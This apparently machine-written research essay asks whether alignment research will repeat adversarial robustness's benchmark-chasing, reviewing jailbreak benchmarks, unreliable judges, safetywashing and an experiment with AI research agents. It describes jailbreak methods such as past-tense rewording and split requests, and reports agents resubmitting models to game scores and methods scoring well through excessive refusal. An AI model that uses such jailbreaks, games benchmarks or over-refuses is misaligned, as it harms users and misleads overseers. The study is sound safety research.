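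Official texts are even weaker evidence that the rules prevented harm. Articles 10 and 15 don't apply yet, so at most they have led some companies to prepare early. *Null Compliance* concludes that nobody can know whether New York's law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor, because the published audits are such a selective sample. A better test would send matched fictitious applications to employers in New York and in similar cities without such a law, and compare how often each demographic group gets an interview. But without results from before July 2023, even a clear difference between the cities might have other causes.

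## The argument from these precedents to alignment research

Some researchers expect alignment research to repeat the history of robustness and produce thousands of papers with little to show for them. The pessimistic argument has roughly these steps:

1. Main tracks reward work on problems that reviewers can score.
2. The scored problem then displaces the one that motivated the research.
3. Alignment research is entering the main tracks by the same route.
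4. Alignment research will therefore gain papers faster than solutions.

The conclusion that alignment research will gain papers faster than solutions is too weak, because the same is true of almost every growing field. A more useful version is that alignment researchers will solve less by aiming their work at the main conference tracks than they would have otherwise. That can be false even if progress is slow, since the problem may be hard.

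### Problems that reviewers can score

Both precedents fit the claim about scoring. Robustness researchers settled on Mądry's formula, and fairness researchers mostly used criteria that anyone can compute from a list of decisions.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the usual standards of machine learning suit alignment badly. Most papers show that a system can do something and report its average performance, whereas alignment researchers need evidence that a system won't do something, even in the worst case. If a model passes 99.9% of a safety test, the 0.1% it fails matters more than the score. Adversarial robustness complicates this argument, because robust accuracy is itself a worst-case score and reviewers readily accepted it.

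It is believable that the main tracks tend to favor work that is easy to score, but work that is hard to score also gets in. Interpretability is the largest topic among the safety papers that Silva counted, although it has no counterpart to robust accuracy. But the number of papers on agent foundations barely changed while work on attacks and defenses multiplied. Reviewers may have favored attacks and defenses because they are easier to score, though the arrival of chatbots also gave researchers something new to attack.

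### Whether the score displaces the problem

In *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) was still asking what the research was for, nine years after the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks. His slides list three possible aims: general reliability, resistance to the worst possible attack, and resistance to practical attacks. Most papers measured something close to the second aim, with a limit on how much an attack could change the pixels.

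Companies have made little use of the results. Carlini (2024), in *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, observes that the largest models of the time used neither adversarial training nor randomized smoothing, a certified defense that combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input. One would expect this if work on the pixel problem had displaced work on the real one, but also if the real problem were too hard, because developers ignore defenses that don't work well, whatever the researchers were aiming at.

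Research on language models at first went wrong in the opposite direction. Researchers mostly attacked real chatbots in any way they could, rather than setting themselves a toy problem such as jailbreaks of a fixed length. By early 2025, critics were complaining that the field had too little agreement on what to measure, which makes it unlikely that any one score had displaced the real problem.

A model that scores well on one test can still fail another. *ReSI* (2026) reports both kinds of result for its training method. After training, jailbreaks from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, succeeded against one model only 2% of the time, but X-Teaming, a different and harder attack, succeeded against the four models in the study in 17% to 43% of attempts.

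### Carlini's warning

In a talk called *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini bluntly warned alignment researchers that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem.

Defenses against adversarial examples were also unusually easy to test, because anyone who can train a classifier can attack it by much the same method used to train it. Security researchers have no such method for ordinary software and must look for bugs one by one. Even with this advantage, machine learning researchers kept publishing defenses at leading conferences that didn't work.

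Alignment researchers usually have no mathematical definition of a successful attack. Nobody can write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. An automated search would also need a score that rises gradually as it gets closer to success, so researchers often use the probability that the model's answer begins with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". Even if the search fails to raise this probability, another way of asking may still succeed. Carlini expects the history of robustness to repeat itself "but worse", with defenses that nobody can check automatically.

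Carlini's advice is to avoid any problem that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. One such problem is building a chatbot that never reveals a bomb recipe, whatever the user types. He said there were many ways to choose a different problem, but he didn't name any.

He applies the warning to accidents as well as attacks, arguing that if a determined attacker can't make a model deceive its users, the model is unlikely to start doing so by chance. This is sound, but a model that an attacker can trick may still behave well with everyone else, so researchers who only need to prevent accidents may have an easier task.

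When a questioner asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini agreed that it might, because text has far fewer dimensions. But a message of a thousand words, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, still allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 numbers, and an attacker who can change each by at most 8/255 has at most 17 values to choose from for each, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. Researchers still can't defend that smaller space, so the number of options is a poor guide to how hard defense will be. Carlini worried mainly about checking whether defenses work. He said he could do this in two days for an image defense, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

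### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, develop this worry across six research areas.

Unlearning, which means making a model forget something, shows how definitions have become vaguer. The original goal was to make a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example. Now researchers want a language model to forget a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter books. Material from the books also appears in reviews and fan discussions, so it is unclear what the model would have to forget.

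The problems are harder to solve partly because human experts could still find better jailbreaks than automated methods could. Language model developers therefore can't rely on a program to generate strong attacks during adversarial training, and mostly train against attacks people have already found.

Evaluation is difficult because researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers and the judge recognizes 80 of them. A defender who uses the same judge as a filter blocks those 80. The judge labels the other 20 harmless, so the defense gets a perfect score even though those 20 still reach users. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) reports that such judges do not reliably measure robustness.

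Rando and colleagues answer several objections, including that jailbreaks are a simpler problem than adversarial images. According to this objection, a classifier must recognize real guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it, but a chatbot never needs to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the chatbot would have to refuse.

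Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept this for typical attacks but say that worst-case security has barely improved. They are right to separate the two, but their claim of little progress is also uncertain if nobody can measure the worst case reliably.

They want authors to say whether a paper is meant to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A paper exposing a danger can be useful without a precise measure of harm. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the pixel limit. This shows that they blame bad evaluation more than the choice of a toy problem, since the recommendation would be odd if the pixel limit had led robustness research astray.

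### How a leaderboard can be both cause and remedy

Schwinn and colleagues blame the pursuit of benchmark scores but still recommend leaderboards. These positions are compatible because a leaderboard both measures methods and influences what researchers work on.

Before 2020, the worst failures came from measurement, because researchers often tested their own defenses badly. A leaderboard run by someone else largely fixes this. But leaderboards may still do harm by influencing what researchers choose to study, since even a perfectly measured score can draw people toward a problem that doesn't matter.

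Schwinn's group proposes starting with benchmarks where an attack's success is easy to measure. One would test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harmful advice. Another would use a model that developers have trained to reveal a secret key only when the user enters a particular phrase. Researchers would know that a successful input exists, so if an attack didn't find one, they wouldn't mistake its failure for robustness, as happens with gradient masking.

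They also want academics to work mainly on open models that anyone can run, and reviewers to discourage attacks without public code. The toolbox *AdversariaLLM* (2025) is one attempt at a shared framework for such experiments.

Simple tests can miss real attacks, a drawback that Schwinn's group acknowledges. For example, rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. People discovered this after automated attacks had missed it, and a benchmark for slurs would hardly have helped them find it.

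A leaderboard can reduce this risk by combining several tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents compete to fix problems such as deception and jailbreaks. They scored each method on three to five benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. The winning methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

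### FAR.AI and the crowded field

The research nonprofit FAR.AI drew a different lesson in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It described robustness as an area where many researchers had made only modest progress and one more would probably add little. It didn't blame benchmarks or conferences.

FAR.AI was mainly concerned about helper models, which developers use to train or check a more powerful system. In training on human feedback, for example, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main system is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has adversarial examples, this training will tend to find them, and the main system will get high scores for bad behavior even without a human attacker. By Carlini's standard, then, much of alignment does contain the adversarial example problem.

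More capable systems may still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The organization gave a 20% chance that someone would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. It called these figures subjective. It counted the problem as solved if attackers could no longer cause a catastrophe in practice, which is a much weaker requirement than perfect accuracy.

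Its preferred alternative was alignment that tolerates faulty models. Developers could keep the main system from querying the tools that check it, or use several independent checks so that fooling one isn't enough. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with an improved overseer, which would then only need to resist tricks that had already worked once. These are concrete problems of the kind Carlini recommended. However, attacks often transfer between models, so several checks may fail together.

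Cryptography gives some hope that a field can produce secure systems after repeated failures. Researchers broke code after code for decades, including the Data Encryption Standard of 1975, which they broke in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, still appears secure in practice. However, FAR.AI didn't claim that machine learning will follow the same course.

### What mainstream attention can contribute

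Growth in the number of papers can also be beneficial. In *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, the security researcher Dawn Song welcomes the exponential growth of work on adversarial examples and says it has raised public awareness. Objects from her group's physical attacks are now in the permanent collection of London's Science Museum.

A larger field also has more people who can find mistakes, as the re-tests of image defenses showed. The same may be happening with language models, since *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) lists the study of unreliable judges as accepted by ICML in 2026.

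Some methods carry over. Researchers who study jailbreaks already use threat models and adaptive attacks, and some use a form of adversarial training that perturbs a language model's internal activations instead of its input text. The sanity checks carry over less well. If an image defense survives an attack that can change the image without limit, the test must be faulty. But automated attacks on language models often fail even without a limit, so surviving one is little evidence that the defense works or that the test is faulty.

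Mainstream work can influence rules too, as the mention of adversarial examples in the EU AI Act suggests.

Developers now train chatbots using Christiano's idea of learning from human preferences, which gives alignment research a practical success that robustness research lacks. This is a counterexample to the claim that main-track alignment work produces only papers, though a limited one, because jailbreaks still work on chatbots trained this way.

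### Where the analogy may break

Alignment has no agreed metric for all its researchers to optimize, but this is weak protection against small, doubtful improvements, because fairness researchers produced many of them without a single leaderboard. Fairness may be a better precedent than adversarial robustness, since fairness and alignment both involve disputed values and several competing measures.

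Schwinn's group doubts that independent researchers will re-test language-model defenses as often as they re-tested image defenses, partly because many of the most important models are closed. In 2023, researchers built jailbreaks on open models that also worked on proprietary chatbots. Companies soon updated some of the chatbots, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had fixed the weakness or only blocked those particular attacks. Size is also an obstacle, since the smallest language models in such tests often have 7 billion parameters, while the largest network in Bartoldson's CIFAR-10 study had 316 million. Less re-testing would let errors in alignment research last longer.

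Much alignment research also happens at large companies, which can apply a method directly to a widely used product. Schwinn's group thinks universities are unlikely to lead in large-scale alignment and should instead provide reliable, independent tests. If so, conference habits influence alignment less than they influenced robustness. Paper counts also become a poor measure of progress, because a company can solve a problem without publishing the solution, or claim to have solved it without letting anyone check.

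Alignment researchers may also have less time. Robustness researchers took about seven years to get from Szegedy's paper to a reliable standard test. Rapid progress in AI could make a similar delay in alignment far more damaging, though not in itself more likely.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems did little of the research in either precedent. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten alignment failures. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and posted the result on a shared leaderboard. It repeated these steps for up to 48 hours.

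The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison favored the agents, because each person submitted an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes the model that did the research. But the improvements held up on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large, which many published image defenses could not have matched.

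On sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic approach. The monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems because benchmarks for them already existed. Much of alignment has no such benchmarks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment includes many vague tasks on which neither people nor AI systems can reliably recognize mistakes. Automated research could then look convincing despite serious errors and give people false confidence.

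Automation could therefore widen the gap between problems with scores and problems without them, but it could also free people to work on the problems without scores. If agents can try hundreds of methods on a benchmark in two days at about $4 an hour each, a human researcher gains little by trying one more. Designing a test for a failure that nobody can yet measure would be a better use of the researcher's time, if reviewers give credit for it.

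### Predictions that could fail

The pessimistic argument is useful only if some result could count against it. The table gives five predictions. Their cutoffs are judgment calls, but they set in advance what would count as a failure.

| If the pessimists are right | Evidence against them |
|---|---|
| Strong re-tests will defeat most language-model defenses from the main tracks. | In a random sample of 30 recent defenses, at least 20 keep most of their claimed protection. |
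| New papers will concentrate on problems with automatic scores. | Work on scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk rises from about 1% of safety papers to 5% by 2028. |
| Improvements will disappear outside the benchmarks that researchers optimized. | The leading methods also lead on tests that other people write afterwards. |
| Developers will ignore the published methods. | By 2028, the makers of the largest models document their use of several main-track methods published since 2023. |
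| Main-track work will rely on fixed benchmarks more than other alignment work does. | Papers on the same topics outside the main tracks use them just as often. |

The sample of 30 is large enough to be informative, because if only half of all such defenses worked, 20 or more would survive in only about one sample in twenty. The re-tests would need skilled human attackers, though, because an ineffective defense can survive a weak automated attack.

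The results from Chen's group are some evidence against the prediction that improvements will disappear on new tests. But they come from one team and mostly small models, so they don't refute the prediction yet.

Only the comparison with work outside the main tracks tests whether mainstream status is the cause. The other four predictions could come true just because alignment is difficult. This comparison is still flawed because authors may send their benchmark papers to conferences and publish the rest elsewhere. Following the same researchers over time would help. If they turned to fixed benchmarks only after they began submitting to the main tracks, the pessimists would have much better evidence.

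The optimistic case should also be tested. Its best support from robustness research is that the main conferences published corrections of their own papers, in one case within months. If ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS publish hardly any re-tests of alignment methods by 2028, the case will lose this support. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite one could be as high as 28%, and a new paper can't cite a re-test that hasn't happened yet.

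## Signs of the same pattern in alignment research

Some of these predictions run to 2028, but alignment research already has shared benchmarks, audits of those benchmarks, and an experiment in which AI agents tried to score as high on them as possible.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Jailbreak research got its own shared benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, in 2024. It has a direct link to image robustness research, since Francesco Croce and Maksym Andriushchenko, who are listed first on the RobustBench paper, also worked on JailbreakBench.

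Both benchmarks measure the attack success rate. Researchers send a model a fixed list of harmful requests, usually after an attack has disguised them, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether each answer complies:

attack success rate = requests that got an answer judged harmful / all requests

A lower rate means a safer model. HarmBench's test set contains 400 requests. JailbreakBench also publishes finished jailbreak prompts, so different groups can test their models on the same inputs.

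The HarmBench total combines different kinds of failure, including copyright violations. Schwinn and colleagues object that some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text. Those models get a worse robustness score because of a design choice.

It is hard to tell whether later papers report mostly small gains. RobustBench's records can be compared over time because one team ran the same test on every model. Language model researchers mostly adapt attack code to their own software, and Schwinn's group warns that details such as the chat format can change the results. Some reported scores also leave little room for small gains. For example, the 2% attack success rate for ReSI, the training method mentioned earlier, would be eight requests out of 400.

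The test sets are also small. Near a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 points on HarmBench's 400 requests, compared with 0.5 points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in RobustBench. A gain that would be convincing on RobustBench could therefore easily be luck on HarmBench.

### Judges that mistake harmless answers for harmful ones

Image benchmarks don't need a judge, because the correct label is known in advance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines how much a judge can distort a jailbreak score. Schwinn and his co-authors ran five common attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They kept only answers that one automatic judge had rated harmful, and people then labeled 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered just 1,437 of these answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to this count, apparently by mistake, since it also says that the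 most harmless rating was the most common.)

The group then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did little better than guessing.

This sample was hard because it contained only answers that one judge had already flagged as harmful. Judges would do better on an ordinary mix, which includes many plain refusals. The sample also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. But an attack success rate counts the answers that a judge flags, so errors on those answers directly affect published results.

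Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. If an attack collects 100 harmless answers to each request and counts as a success when any one of them is flagged, it will "succeed" on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the requests. One of the five attacks in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

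In image research, bad tests mostly made defenses look too strong, but a bad judge can also make attacks look too strong. An attack may score higher only because it causes more judging errors. Schwinn's group now offers a set of requests whose answers are easier to judge. This should make scores more reliable, but the set may leave out subtle harms such as propaganda, which the group expects to be harder to detect than explicit violence.

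Many other safety benchmarks share the weakness of simple scoring. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks that their designers specified in advance. It also found that 166 rely mainly on a pass-or-fail rate, typically without a confidence interval, and only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harms.

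A pass rate is also a poor guide to how often people will encounter a failure. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older chatbot, had similar refusal rates for requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful requests (95.1%). But hateful requests were almost three times as common, so failures to refuse them would occur about six times as often as failures on self-harm requests.

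### When a safety score measures general ability

Even a reliable score can rise for the wrong reason. A larger model knows more and reasons better, which may improve its result on a safety benchmark although nobody has worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check for this:

1. Test many models on benchmarks of general ability. They used 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the benchmarks on the same scale.
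2. Combine the twelve results into one capability score per model. They used the first principal component, the weighted sum along which the models differ most. It captured 71% of the variation between the chat models.
3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With n models, and d the difference between a model's two ranks, it is (if there are no ties):

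ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The twelve ability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. A safety benchmark with a correlation this high is about as closely tied to general ability as the ability benchmarks are. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

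| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.31 |
| HarmBench, two automated attacks | Refusing harmful requests | −0.43 and −0.28 |
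| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A developer could raise the first three scores in the table just by training a larger model and then present the gain as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. More capable models do worse on the last two benchmarks in the table.

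Results can depend on the choice of metric. Ren and colleagues examined two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same test questions, one measure had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy and the other 0.96.

This method compares different models, so it can't show whether a particular training technique made one model safer. Researchers can test that by training the same model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers will keep running such controls, because later papers in other areas dropped similar ones. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

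The jailbreak results are the most relevant to the robustness precedent. With only 26 models, chance easily produces correlations of 0.2 in either direction, so the true values may be near zero, but they are clearly not high. The image attacks give a similar result. Among 63 adversarially trained classifiers, accuracy under projected gradient descent had a correlation of −0.42 with ordinary accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore wasn't just a measure of general ability. Gains on it still became very slow, so a benchmark can pass the safetywashing test and still encourage incremental work.

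### Newer tests on AI agents

The models in *Safetywashing* all date from before 2025. In the nearest newer study, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The study isn't a replication, because they measured general ability with only two knowledge tests.

One of the four benchmarks, R-Judge, shows a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

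F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1 than this program, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Whether R-Judge tracks general ability again depends on the metric. F1 correlated with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model recognized as harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested just nine models. They also saw an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it vanished at 18 models. These changes are a reason to be careful with all such correlations, including those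 from Ren's 26 models.

The agent benchmarks also give conflicting results about which models are safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it labeled 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from being unable to do it, so a weak model may look safe because it can't complete the tasks.

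*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines this confusion in eight agents that operate phones. General capability had a correlation of 0.91 with one of the paper's measures but only 0.24 with its conditional safety score. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that use computers, leaves out failed runs and still finds that more capable models are generally safer. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that models with more knowledge did worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (a correlation of −0.44).

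Newer models aren't reliably safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. On its measure of violations, the newer models scored lower in five families and higher in four. The increases of 23 percentage points for Grok and 15 for GPT were too large to be sampling error.

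There is some evidence of small gains. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks and notes that adding safety instructions to an agent's prompt reduces unsafe behavior by only 5–10% on several of them. But such instructions are a quick fix, and their small effect doesn't show that researchers are chasing scores.

### Ten alignment failures and the cost of a fixed target

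Chen and colleagues come closest to a controlled experiment on what optimizing a benchmark does. Their agents, described in the last section, worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, power seeking, hallucination and reward hacking. For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve. They scored a training method by the share of the remaining gap it closed on each benchmark:

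gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half of the gap. For jailbreaks, the agents optimized for HarmBench and two sets of prompts from JailbreakBench. The researchers held back a third benchmark, StrongREJECT, and never told the agents it existed. The agents also never saw any test questions.

On all ten failures, the method that ranked first on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on that failure's held-out benchmark. Chen's group then used Petri, an automated audit in which one language model generates new situations to provoke the failure and exchanges up to five turns with the trained model. The chosen methods reduced the failure in almost every test. The same language model was both auditor and judge, so the doubts about judges apply here too.

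The results were very different when the agents had only one benchmark to optimize. One team worked on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data a model reads. It closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark but only 2% on a second, and on a third the model got worse. Three teams working on jailbreaks each optimized a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's best method on three benchmarks the team had not seen, the average change was close to zero.

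The agents also found that they could score well by making the model refuse more requests. On HarmBench, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap, while methods that passed a check for this closed 29%. One of the over-refusing models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A jailbreak benchmark without such a check would have ranked the over-refusing methods highly.

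This is good evidence that optimizing for a single fixed target can produce large gains that mean little, and that using several targets helps. It also means that the pattern can arise without conferences, reviewers or career incentives. Chen and colleagues can't yet say how many benchmarks are enough, and they found that how much the gains transfer depends on which benchmarks the agents optimize.

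Even with several benchmarks, the last gains on the leaderboard may achieve little. For two failures, Chen's group used Petri to audit methods from different places on the leaderboard. Petri gives scores from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
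| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came by the middle of the leaderboard. If this is typical, researchers competing for first place are mostly competing for points that don't matter outside the benchmark. But four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish that. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small models may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do, or that further gains are real but too slow for this test to detect.

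Luck also becomes a bigger problem when attempts are cheap. The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 equally good methods made independent mistakes, the best would beat the average by roughly nine points on one benchmark through luck alone. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this effect. At $4 an hour for each agent, two days of work by five agents costs at most $960 in model fees, so almost any research group could afford enough attempts for luck to distort a benchmark's top score. Most of the cheating that Chen's monitor caught was an attempt to exploit this kind of luck.

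The methods had a side effect similar to the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training. On all ten failures, the chosen method made the model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of the cases. These methods passed the researchers' capability check because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Competition also narrowed the search. In one test on jailbreaks, the researchers started five agents with five different ideas from human experts. After about 20 attempts, the extra variety was gone, and the agents soon settled on one family of methods. In another test, the researchers accepted only unusual proposals. The resulting method was much safer under audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. So the usual search had missed a better approach in one of two cases. Critics of RobustBench suspect that the dominance of adversarial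 training likewise reflects a search that missed better approaches.

Chen and colleagues also tried a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training data. In 60 hours, using only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But here the agent optimized directly for the Petri audit score, so the score isn't an independent test, and it covers only the ten failures.

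### Work that does not fit the pattern

Some useful alignment research had no leaderboard. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in an interpretability paper that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Two years later, Chen's agents were editing this direction as part of their defenses against jailbreaks. The same finding can also help someone remove refusals, so it isn't purely a gain for safety.

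Filters are another exception. Attempts to detect adversarial images before they reached the classifier mostly failed, but for language models, Schwinn's group acknowledges strong results from separate classifiers that check requests and answers. A filter can look for harmful meaning in a text, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label. This is a reason to expect some defenses to work better than their image counterparts did, although the group also reports that judges, which do a similar job, are unreliable.

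Some work published outside the conferences relies on fixed benchmarks, and some doesn't. Petri is an open-source tool whose scenarios change with each audit, so it is harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions. Some of the reward hacking tests in Chen's experiment come from a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish informally, so the forum evidently produces benchmarks as well as theory. Chen's experiment, with its leaderboard and hundreds of small variations, is also a preprint. If people outside the main tracks optimize fixed benchmarks too, it is harder to blame the main tracks for the habit. These few cases don't show how common the habit is outside the main tracks, and Silva counted only main-track papers.

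Problems without any benchmark are the hardest to assess. Work on them can still contain the unnoticed errors that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of, and these errors may be harder to catch because no score could reveal them.

### Early signs and established trends

In their 2025 position paper, Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their arguments after a year or more and invited critics to join in. They don't appear to have published this retrospective yet. *A Coin Flip for Safety* partly fulfills the promise, since it uses human labels to test their earlier complaint about judges, and it uses the shared attack software that the group built between the two papers.

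The two re-tests cited, both from 2024 papers, broke language-model defenses that had looked robust. Two papers are too few to predict how a random sample of 30 defenses would perform if re-tested.

The best-established trend is the reliance on automatic scores. Silva found it in 94% of safety papers, and the review of benchmarks by Yu's group supports this finding. Separate groups have also documented flaws in the judges, in the metrics and in the scores' link to general ability. But widespread use of flawed scores doesn't by itself amount to incrementalism.

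The evidence that gains on one benchmark fail to carry over to another is preliminary. It comes from one team, which had AI agents do the research, mostly on small models, though the effect was large in both of the failures tested. The evidence for the flattening above the middle of the leaderboard is weaker still, and Chen and colleagues present it as an open question. Repeating both tests with methods that people published at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS would show whether human researchers have the same problem.
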